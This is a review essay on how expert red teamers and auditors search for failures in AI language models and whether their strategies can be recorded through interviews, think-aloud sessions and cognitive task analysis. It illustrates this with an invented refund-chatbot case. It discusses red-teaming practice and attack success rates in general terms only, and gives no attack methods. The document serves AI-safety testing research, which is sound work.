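# How Expert Red Teamers and Auditors Search for AI Failures, and Whether Their Strategies Can Be Captured and Automated

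## What expert testers know and why researchers try to record it

Finding failures in a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depends on choosing where to look, because the model accepts any text a person types and no one could try it all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word messages. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, and models also hold long conversations, read documents and operate software. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it released an automated testing tool in October 2025 because the range of possible behaviours far exceeds what researchers can test by hand.

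Even with more testing, testers still have to choose what to look for. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six public testing exercises and found that people under time pressure sometimes kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce. Harder areas could go completely untested. Automated testing can have the same problem. The journalist Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a larger set of successful attacks may only be one attack repeated. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that it is often unclear how to find failures that appear only in rare or critical situations.

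Some people are good at finding failures in AI systems but often cannot explain how they do it. Researchers have tried to learn what they know through interviews, recorded test sessions and experiments with planted flaws.

### Red teaming, auditing and debugging

Red teaming means probing an AI system to make it fail, so that people can understand or fix the failure. The US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and it later spread to computer security. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object that this definition leaves nearly everything unspecified, including which flaws matter, who should look for them and with what resources.

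In practice, a threat model largely determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a failure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a threat model as an account of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank might give them lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about people talking their way in.

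In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdsourced testers had limited time and could only send messages to the model, whereas subject experts had looser limits and sometimes received versions without safety guardrails. A red team succeeds when it produces a failure that the threat model covers. Many teams report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target model (the model under test) shows the unwanted behaviour. CSET counts a failed attack as evidence that the security works, which is fair, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill.

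An audit is a systematic examination of an AI system's behaviour that ends in a finding, whether or not the examiner acts as an adversary. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) lists several designs. In a scraping audit, experts send queries to a system and compare the outputs; in a "sock puppet" audit, they use programs that impersonate different kinds of users. Unlike these two, a code audit requires access to the system's internals. For leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes deep access for independent auditors and graded levels of assurance. An audit can succeed without revealing a fault, since showing that a system treats two groups alike is also a finding.

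Feffer and colleagues cite an older view that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about possible weaknesses. AI researchers often ignore this distinction. For example, *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment auditing" as another name for automated red teaming.

Debugging starts with a known or suspected failure, and the aim is to find and remove its cause. Developers usually do this work, and they may have access to the training data, the code and the model's internal workings. Debugging succeeds when the failure is gone and the fix has broken nothing else. The activities support one another. For example, *Model Science* (2025) notes that the weaknesses red teaming exposes inform debugging. All of the activities also require skill in deciding what to test next.

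### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but cannot readily put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the idea famous. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell" and gave cycling as an example. A cyclist can have an "entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how to keep balance and still cycle happily.

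Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. A batter attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat. A batter who looks at the bat plays the stroke badly, because nobody can rely on a detail while giving it full attention. If Polanyi is right, asking experts to explain each move as they make it could worsen the performance that researchers are trying to study.

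Polanyi thought the details could sometimes be discovered. In some experiments, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Polanyi remarked that such cues are easy to observe once they have been identified. An observer can therefore find some parts of a skill, but a learner still has to discover how to combine them. Medical students, for example, read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, under a teacher.

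People use the word "tacit" for quite different things, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to write the knowledge down.

A good deal of what expert testers know has simply never been written down. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, calls this relational tacit knowledge. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a red teamer may always start a fresh conversation after a refusal but never think to mention it, and an interviewer can learn this by asking the right question.

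Other knowledge has become automatic. An experienced tester may reword a failed question in a second or two without noticing any decision, much as a cyclist steers without noticing. An interview a week later will probably miss this, but a recording of the session is more likely to capture it. Collins calls the bodily kind, such as the cyclist's, somatic tacit knowledge, and holds that people could in principle make it explicit.

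Knowledge that lies in perception or lived experience is the hardest to record. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from pictures and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. In testing, what people notice can depend on their life experience. DeVos and colleagues argue that expert audits can fail when the auditors lack the cultural background to recognise harmful behaviour or know where to look for it. They give the example of Twitter users who suspected that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces over Black ones and worked together to test the idea on many images. Collins's nearest category is collective tacit knowledge, which depends on sharing a society's life and which Collins thinks nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". The match is loose, since recognising someone's walk depends little on social life.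 But where testing skill depends on perception or lived experience, a written guide will not replace the tester, and it may work better to collect examples or recruit people with the relevant experience.

Collins warns that these kinds usually occur together. They also feel the same to the expert, so "I just knew" could mean any of them. It is also unsettled how much of this knowledge will never be put into words. Collins (2001) distinguished unrecognised knowledge, much of which people come to explain as a science matures, from abilities such as speaking one's native language correctly, which people acquire only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Some philosophers expect even those abilities to be explained one day. AI testing is a young field, so a fair amount of what its experts "just know" is probably knowledge that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

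### Strategies, techniques and heuristics

The knowledge that experts can state varies in generality. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot, and a tester wants to know whether it misstates the refund terms. An ordinary customer could believe a wrong answer without anyone acting maliciously.

A strategy is a general plan for where and how to look for failures. In this example, the tester might ask the same refund question on behalf of many different customers and check every answer against the shop's written policy. A technique is a specific action that carries out the strategy, such as writing a message that assumes a wrong deadline to see whether the chatbot corrects it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing the next test when there isn't time to run them all. For example, the tester could start with cases where two rules overlap, such as faulty goods returned after the normal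 deadline.

Techniques usually go out of date sooner than strategies. The shop may update its chatbot next month to catch wrong deadlines, but comparing answers across customers will make sense as long as shops have refund policies. Researchers make this distinction when they catalogue expertise. An interview study by Nanna Inie and colleagues, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) summarises, listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Heuristics are hard to recover from a log of a test session, because the log records only the tests the person ran, not those they considered and passed over.

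### Foraging and sensemaking

A tester also has to interpret the answers. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defined sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who co-wrote that paper, later developed a fuller model by studying intelligence analysts. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for recording the judgements behind skilled work. Many studies of how people test AI systems use terms from this model.

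The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches the available sources, collects whatever looks relevant in a "shoebox", and then puts the items that bear on the question into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges that evidence into a schema, an organised group of observations, then forms hypotheses and builds a case to present to others. DeVos and colleagues stress that the analyst may cycle through these steps instead of going straight from start to finish.

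A tester of the refund chatbot might ask forty questions and save the six odd answers, which is foraging. Sorting the six by product reveals nothing, but sorting them by who is asking reveals that all six concern gifts. From this new schema, the tester forms the hypothesis that the chatbot confuses the person who received an item with the person who paid for it. The tester then goes back to foraging, with questions about gifts and others that would show if the hypothesis is wrong. Russell and colleagues thought people generally underrate the power of rearranging the same information in this way.

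Each loop can go wrong in its own way. Pirolli and Card's theory in *Information foraging* is that people adapt their search, when they can, to gain valuable information at the highest rate. That would explain why the hurried testers kept looking for one easy kind of failure. This makes sense if the exercise rewards the number of failures found, but it covers a wide range of risks poorly.

In the sensemaking loop, the danger is updating a hypothesis badly. In *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013) had people estimate from clues on a map which of several groups was behind an event, then compared their estimates with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. They counted an estimate more concentrated than the Bayesian one as confirmation bias, or giving too much weight to evidence that supports the current hypothesis. They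 counted a more evenly spread estimate as anchoring, or failing to move far enough from the starting point. Their computer simulation correctly predicted the presence and size of both biases, along with two others. Map puzzles are quite different from AI testing, but a tester who has settled on the gift hypothesis and asks only about gifts clearly risks confirmation bias.

Pirolli and Card's model describes the stages of a search but doesn't specify which schema a good tester would try next. Researchers most want to learn about that choice from experts.

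### Accuracy and transfer

One reason to record what expert testers know is that their attention is scarce. Slater and colleagues call human red teaming costly and difficult to scale. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) describes it as episodic, because a team may find important weaknesses in one version of a system and then nobody tests the next version as hard. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that automated tools need human experts to supply the first examples and principles in any domain that has no data yet.

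Recording what expert testers know is pressing in 2026 because AI agents run much of the testing from instructions that people write. Petri, for example, turns seed instructions (short human-written descriptions of a scenario or concern) into simulated conversations with a target model. Anthropic released the tool, has since handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that properties of the instructions predicted attack success rates even when the attacking model and its method stayed the same.

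Researchers therefore need to find out whether they can record experts' strategies accurately, and whether the recorded strategies transfer, meaning that they stay useful when another person or an AI system applies them.

Experts may describe their own methods inaccurately, like the cyclist with the wrong theory of balance. Researchers therefore need to check an expert's account against other evidence, such as a log of what the expert did or a flaw whose location they already know. They also need to test separately whether the account helps other testers, because an accurate account may be useless to a beginner and a mistaken one may happen to help. Polanyi observed that teaching a skill relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. When a novice does well with an expert's checklist, some of the credit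 may therefore belong to the novice. Similarly, a capable AI model that follows a seed instruction might have found the same failure without it. Researchers can only tell by comparing the same tester's results with and without the expert's record.

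## Methods for eliciting expert knowledge

To record what an expert knows, researchers can listen while the expert works or interview the expert afterward. Psychologists developed the standard procedures for both decades ago, working with chess players, firefighters, nurses and soldiers.

Because experts' time is limited, *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) recommends that researchers start with manuals and other documents. In a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, for example, asking an expert what limestone is would have wasted their time. But documents leave out a lot. A weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, she expected pilots to stay on the ground until after lunch. Hoffman thought this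 heuristic was very valuable but doubted that any official procedure would include it.

The researcher also has to decide who counts as an expert. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that rank and years of service are often poor guides to performance. The best people may be too busy to take part, or may dislike talking about their work. The number of failures each AI tester has found would also be a poor measure of expertise, since a tester can find the same easy failure many times.

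### Thinking aloud

In a concurrent think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they do a task. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gave the method its theoretical basis, a model in which people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. If this model is right, a recording will miss any information they use without attending to it.

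A think-aloud study needs a task that uses the expert's real skill in a setting where talking does no harm. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would give the opponent an advantage. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot avoided this problem by showing players positions from unfamiliar games and asking them to think aloud while choosing the next move. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) reports that later research confirmed that performance on this task is closely related to tournament skill. Studies of AI testing can use a less artificial task, because a chatbot that takes only typed messages can't hear the tester.

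The researcher tells participants to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts without describing or explaining them. This is hard because most people expect to explain themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up exercises, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. A good recording of that exercise consists of fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four", not an explanation of how multiplication works.

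Explaining a thought takes more thinking than voicing it, because the speaker has to unpack it, make clear what each word refers to and check that a listener could follow. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly strategies, which are easier to describe. In 1993 they reviewed about 30 newer studies and found the results consistent with their account. People who only voiced their thoughts went through the same sequence of thoughts as people who worked in silence, while people who explained their thoughts often performed differently, and usually better.

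The rule has exceptions. Thinking aloud has changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles, and it generally slows people down. Researchers who use it with AI testers should probably have them work silently in some sessions and compare the results.

If a researcher sits beside the tester of the shop's refund chatbot and keeps asking "Why did you pick that customer?", the tester may start to pick customers whose choice is easy to explain. The tester might even find more failures this way, but the session would no longer show how they normally work. Usability researchers, who watch people think aloud while using a product, often ask for explanations as well as thoughts, so the instructions given to participants in any think-aloud study are worth checking.

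Psychologists disagree about how much of an expert's thinking this method can reach. Ericsson and Simon say that experts have not automated their thinking, since their recordings are full of planning, evaluation and reasoning. Klein and MacGregor hold that experts often act on recognition and so find it hard to say what their decisions rest on. Their evidence comes from different kinds of work. De Groot's chess players had a position to study, while a fire commander may have less than a minute to decide. An AI tester usually has time to plan the next question, as a chess player does, but noticing that a reply looks odd probably depends more on recognition.

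In a retrospective session, the expert works in silence and reports afterwards, sometimes while watching a recording of the work. Talking can't disturb the task, but the expert may forget some details or invent others. Concurrent reports, given during the task, also leave things out, but *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that they yielded more material and more insight into the steps of a decision.

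Researchers divide the transcript from either kind of session into statements and sort them into categories such as "observation", "goal" and "hypothesis". Hoffman says they typically look for at least 85% agreement between people who sort the same transcript independently. The categories depend on the purpose. In a project to build planning software for US Air Force airlifts, the researchers wanted rules a computer could follow. From a rambling answer about parking spots and cargo loaders, they extracted the rule that to limit the number of aircraft on the ground, one changes the interval between arrivals and departures.

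A concurrent session takes the expert little more time than the task and the warm-up. The researchers do most of the work, because they have to transcribe and sort everything.

### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one real and unusual event. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in the 1980s in a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method* on Klein's website.

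The method grew out of what the researchers learned about how commanders decide. Klein and MacGregor describe a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander first thought of the usual harness and realised it wouldn't work, then rejected a second standard piece of equipment. The third idea was a ladder belt. The commander thought that rescue through and went ahead, without ever comparing the three options with one another. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. Experts recognise a situation as typical, which gives them a sense of what to expect, what to watch and what to do first. If experts decide like this, asking how they weighed their options may only lead them to invent an answer, so it makes more sense to ask what they noticed.

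The interviewer begins by helping the expert choose an incident in which a less experienced person might have failed. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for incidents from the previous three months, although people seemed to remember dramatic ones well even after a year. They also looked for mistakes, which are good evidence of how people use their knowledge.

The expert then tells the whole story with few interruptions. In the studies of firefighters, this made the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator, and the officers became more cooperative. Next, the interviewer and the expert go back over the incident and build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. In Hoffman's shortened version, the expert then reviews and corrects the timeline.

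The next step, deepening, is the slow part. The interviewer stops at each point where the expert's understanding changed or where someone could have acted differently. At each one, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, and what else they could have done and why they didn't. The interviewer also asks whether the situation reminded them of an earlier case and what information they wished they had.

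The interviewer also asks what-if questions. Klein and MacGregor found it useful to ask firefighters what might have happened if they had not taken a particular action, because the answers revealed what the firefighters had been expecting. Another question is what a less experienced officer would have done and where that officer would most likely have gone wrong.

Researchers can turn the answers into several kinds of record. A critical cue inventory lists what the expert noticed and in what context. Klein's team interviewed paramedics, compiled the cues for recognising heart attack victims, including cues that come before the standard symptoms, and based a training video on the list. A situation assessment record shows when new information added detail to the expert's understanding of the situation and when it overturned that understanding.

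Sometimes the stories themselves are the most useful product. One sponsor was considering building an expert system (software that reproduces a specialist's reasoning) to do the work of data analysts. The sponsor dropped the project after reading brief case studies of how the analysts worked.

*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reports that an interviewer may spend up to two hours on one incident. At that rate, ten incidents could take 20 hours of expert time. The interviewer also needs practice and ends up with a large volume of unstructured notes.

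The evidence that the method works is fairly encouraging. Militello cites research in which people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. Their accounts were therefore stable, though they could still have been wrong. In another project, independent nurses judged the findings from interviews with nurses to be accurate and useful, and these findings included expertise missing from the existing training materials. However, Klein and MacGregor admit that they had particular trouble eliciting the cues behind instant recognition, which researchers would most like to have.

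### An invented interview about refund terms

The following made-up interview illustrates the critical decision method, again using the shop's refund chatbot. The shop's written policy allows refunds for 30 days from the date of purchase, whether the customer buys in the shop or online.

The interviewer asks for a recent case in which experience made a difference. The tester chooses one in which the chatbot was giving some customers a refund deadline that was too late. After the tester tells the story, they make a timeline together.

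| Time | What happened | What the tester thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The tester asked about a kettle that a customer bought in the shop on 1 March and took home the same day. The chatbot gave 31 March as the deadline. | The date was right. |
| 10:01 | The tester reread the reply, which counted the 30 days from when the customer "received" the kettle. | The policy says "purchase". |
| 10:04 | The tester considered three possible next tests. | Only one of them would show whether the wording mattered. |
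| 10:06 | The tester asked about a kettle that a customer ordered online on 1 March and that arrived on 13 March. The chatbot gave 12 April as the deadline. | The deadline was 12 days too late. |

The interviewer now goes through the timeline again, starting with the cue, the word "received", and asks why it stood out. The tester says that this chatbot normally repeats the policy's own wording, so the reply should have said "purchase". The different word made the tester suspect that the chatbot was following the rules of other shops.

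The interviewer asks what else the tester could have done at 10:04. The tester had considered repeating the first question ten times, but rejected this because the customer took the kettle home on the day of purchase, so both ways of counting give 31 March. The tester also decided against asking the chatbot which date it counts from, because a chatbot can state a rule correctly and still misapply it. The remaining option was to ask about a customer who bought the kettle on one day and took it home on another.

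When asked where a novice would have stopped, the tester points to 10:00. A novice would have checked 31 March against the policy, marked the answer correct and moved on to the next item.

The interviewer then asks what the tester would have done if the reply had said "purchase". The tester says they would have asked about faulty goods next. This suggests that the word in the actual reply led to the discovery, and that the tester had not already planned to test late deliveries. The interviewer also asks why the parcel took 12 days. The tester explains that a one-day delivery would have produced an error of only one day, which is easy to dismiss as a counting mistake.

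From this, the interviewer could write down a heuristic: when a correct answer words a rule differently from the policy, look for a customer for whom the difference would change the answer, and make the difference large. Another tester could apply it to a chatbot for library fines or train tickets. The chat log would confirm the word "received" and the order of the questions, but the interviewer would have to rely on the tester's account of the two rejected tests.

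### Applied cognitive task analysis

The US Navy wanted its course designers to record this kind of knowledge themselves, without long training in interviewing. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes three shorter interviews designed for them and a table for combining the results. Researchers can use any of the three interviews alone.

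For the task diagram, the expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less. The refund tester might list reading the policy, choosing customers, writing questions, judging answers and reporting problems. If the tester says that choosing customers and judging answers are the difficult steps, the interviewer can spend the remaining time on those two.

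The knowledge audit covers kinds of skill that earlier research found in experts. The interviewer asks about keeping the big picture in view, noticing what others miss, improvising, and spotting when something that should happen doesn't. For each skill, the expert gives a real example, describes the cues and strategies involved, and explains why a novice would find it difficult. For example, a fire commander described how two partners search a building for victims when they can't see. Both stop and hold their breath to listen, because novices sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

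The designers shortened the list of questions so that an audit would fit into an hour. One optional question is about equipment that can mislead people who trust it too much. It would suit AI testing well, because testers often rely on software that grades answers automatically and can grade them incorrectly.

In the simulation interview, the interviewer gives the expert a difficult scenario to work through. The expert lists the main decision points and says for each one what is going on, what to do, which cues matter and what errors an inexperienced person would make. The scenario can be on paper, since Militello and colleagues found, to their surprise, that realism mattered little. Several people can work through the same scenario, so researchers can compare experts with one another and with novices, whereas in critical decision interviews each person usually describes a different incident.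 A researcher studying AI testers could give ten of them the same printed chatbot conversation and ask each what to try next.

Finally, the interviewer combines the interviews in a cognitive demands table. Its usual columns are the difficult part of the job, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. One row from the firefighting interviews covers where to search after an explosion. Novices tend to start at the source, which is the right rule for most other incidents. Experienced commanders start where they are most likely to find people, and check the safety data sheets for the likely locations of dangerous chemicals. A table for the refund tester would include a row on judging an answer that looks correct. The common error would be to check only the date, and the cue would be a change in wording.

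To test whether beginners could use these interviews, Militello and colleagues recruited graduate students with no experience of cognitive task analysis. Twelve worked with fire commanders and 11 with naval electronic warfare technicians. All attended a two-hour introduction. One group then took a six-hour workshop on the new methods, while the others prepared interviews however they thought best. Each student led one interview and observed another, with three hours set aside for each, and then spent four hours turning the notes into training materials. Specialists in each field and psychologists rated the results. Militello reports that after the workshop, the students could obtain relevant and accurate information about how the experts think.

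People could learn the interviews in a day, which is impressive, but the raters judged only the training materials. Nobody measured whether trainees who used them became better firefighters. Militello's later work at a children's hospital comes closer to testing whether such training improves performance. Her team used critical decision interviews to design training for doctors in recognising sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and she reports that the training improved both recognition and patient outcomes.

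### Hackers, reverse engineers and network defenders

*A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes using the critical decision method with programmers expert at debugging complex systems. Security research is closer to red teaming than debugging is, because hackers also look for flaws without knowing where they are.

Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws in software. Some were testers, who check a program before its release, and others were hackers, who report flaws afterwards, often for a reward. Both groups searched in much the same way. They gathered information about the program, worked out how it behaved, identified the places where outside input could reach it, and explored those places until they recognised a flaw. Yet they got different results, largely because their experience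 had given them different knowledge of security. This suggests that a list of steps may not be enough to pass on expertise, since the testers already followed roughly the right steps but lacked the hackers' knowledge of what flaws look like.

Votipka and colleagues (2020) also observed people at work for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*. Their 16 participants were reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its original source code. The researchers recorded what questions the engineers asked about a program, how they answered them and what they decided to do next. The engineers began with an overview, then scanned particular parts of the program, and finally ran focused experiments. They mostly examined the program without running it in the first two phases, then ran it to test specific ideas in the last. A chatbot tester usually has no code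 to scan, so only the last phase carries over easily, and the tester has to get even the overview by experiment.

Network defenders, by contrast, start with far too much data about activity on their systems. *Achieving Cyber Defense Situational Awareness* (D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues, 2005) reports a cognitive task analysis of 41 analysts in seven organisations, using interviews and observation. The results included diagrams of the analysts' workflow and tables of their goals, decisions, necessary knowledge and obstacles. Broadly, the analysts narrowed a large volume of data down to suspicious activity and then worked out what it meant. An AI red teamer who runs thousands of automated tests has a similar problem with the results.

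Researchers who study AI testers have used parts of these methods. Inie and colleagues' interviews with red teamers included live demonstrations, and DeVos and colleagues had people think aloud while they looked for harmful behaviour in algorithms. In a full cognitive task analysis, researchers would also go through particular incidents decision by decision and ask what a novice would have missed at each point.

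### Software that asks questions during the work

All these methods need a trained interviewer, which limits how much expert work anyone can record. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave part of the interviewer's job to software called *ClearFairy*. It works inside Figma, a program for designing websites and apps, and records designers' decisions as they think aloud.

ClearFairy links what a designer says to their on-screen actions and the resulting design, and groups all three into individual decisions. A language model then checks whether the designer gave a sufficient reason for each decision. "The heading looks nicer in bold" is a weak explanation. A strong one refers to the situation, prior knowledge or the alternatives, for example by saying that the heading was getting lost beside a large picture. When an explanation is weak, ClearFairy shows a short question on the screen, which the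 designer can answer when convenient. As it collects answers, it also starts to suggest reasons, which the designer can confirm or revise.

Twelve professional designers did one web design task with ClearFairy and another with ordinary thinking aloud. With ClearFairy, 83.2% of their decisions came with a strong explanation, compared with 13.9% without it, and the designers did not find the work more mentally demanding. They accepted 85% of the reasons the software suggested, some after revision. Son and colleagues also gave the recorded decisions to a language model and asked it to predict what a designer would do next. In 66.7% of cases, the designers preferred these predictions to those the model made without the records.

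The large rise in strong explanations shows that designers gave more complete reasons, but these may not be the reasons they acted on. A designer who sees a plausible reason on the screen may well accept it, particularly if the real one was a vague feeling. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, the designers were also explaining, which could have changed how they designed. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how experts really choose, though it may not matter to a novice who wants to learn good design.

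Similar software for AI testers is easy to imagine, because a chat log already pairs every question with its answer. The software might show the refund tester a message asking why the second kettle took 12 days to arrive. It would be better to show it after the tester finishes with the kettles, since an earlier question could change what the tester tries next.

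## How accurate experts' accounts of their own methods are

A designer who accepts a reason that ClearFairy suggests may be unable to tell whether it was the real one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have this problem even when they explain their choices unaided. On their view, people often explain a choice without consulting any memory of making it. They think of a plausible cause, as an onlooker might, and report that. Their explanation is right when the real cause happens to be obvious and plausible.

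### Plausible causes and actual causes

Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to find several ways to tie them together. Most people missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After a few minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and people then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

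When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited it and denied that the moving cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in everyday choices. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising a related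 pair raised the frequency of the matching answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

An AI tester could easily do the same. Suppose a colleague's complaint about a birthday present prompts the refund tester to ask the chatbot about gifts an hour later. If an interviewer asks why, the tester may say that gifts often cause confusion about refund rules. This may be good advice for a novice, but it isn't why the tester asked.

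Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. However, they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it.

### Reports of current thoughts

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked people for information that had never been in their memory. For example, some researchers asked participants why they had behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison the participants had never made. The stockings are arguably a similar case, since the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers. Other researchers waited too long to ask, or asked questions such as "Why do you suppose you did?", which invite a guess.

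The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that think-aloud sessions record these things. Both sides should therefore trust a tester who says during a test, "It wrote 'received', so I'll try a late delivery" more than one who explains a week later why they are good at finding wrong dates.

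Reports of current thoughts can match behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated a rule on each trial before placing a card. They followed the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, sorting cards is much simpler than testing a chatbot, and people may find it easy to follow a rule they have just stated.

Ericsson and Simon also think that specific reports deserve more trust than general ones. Anyone can claim to have broken a problem into smaller goals. If someone immediately names those goals, and the goals fit the other evidence of how they solved the problem, the report is harder to explain as a guess.

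*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may be aware of weighing up the stockings without knowing why the rightmost pair looked better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with recording expertise, because a novice needs to know what drew the expert's attention.

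Newer experiments suggest that self-reports are more accurate than earlier research indicated. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers checked these reports against the process that computer models inferred from the choices. People's accuracy varied a lot, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. AI testers have a harder task to report on, because nobody lists the options for them in advance.

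There is also good evidence that thinking aloud does not change how well people perform. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also confirmed that explaining one's thoughts tends to improve performance and that talking tends to slow people down, so a tester who thinks aloud in a timed session may get through fewer questions. The meta-analysis measured only whether talking changes performance, so a tester who performs normally while thinking aloud could still leave a great deal unsaid.

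### What experts leave out

The psychologist Karl Duncker remarked that a record of someone's thinking is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Ericsson and Simon describe a later experiment in which people learned to recognise examples of a concept, wrote down the rule they were using and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again from their written rule, and so did people who had never seen the task. The learners' second sorts were more like the newcomers' sorts than like their own first ones, although all the sorts were fairly similar. The learners had evidently known something that they hadn't written down.

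Researchers who study training often give a figure for how much experts omit. Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011), in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The paper describes a training workshop and gives no source for the figure.

A 2014 study of surgeons, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, found almost the same percentage. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure to open an airway through the front of the neck, and then interviewed them about it using cognitive task analysis. The researchers also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

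While teaching, the experts omitted on average 71% of the knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of all the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards. Even after prompting, they left out about 15 of the 46 steps on average.

The 73% is based on very little data. Three surgeons could each have mentioned five decisions, and together they omitted about 11 of the 15. Even if those 15 omissions and mentions were independent, the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The reference list also came from surgeons, so it would lack any step that all of them left out. On the other hand, a surgeon who does the procedure slightly differently might seem to have omitted a step.

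The surgical study is good evidence that experts unintentionally leave out important decisions, but 70% is not a useful estimate for red teamers. A cricothyrotomy has a more or less fixed sequence of steps, so researchers can count what is missing from a surgeon's account. In an open-ended search for AI failures, each test depends on the last answer, and nobody has a complete list of the decisions a tester ought to report. Testers could omit less than surgeons because they have time to think between questions, or more because they never have to follow a standard procedure.

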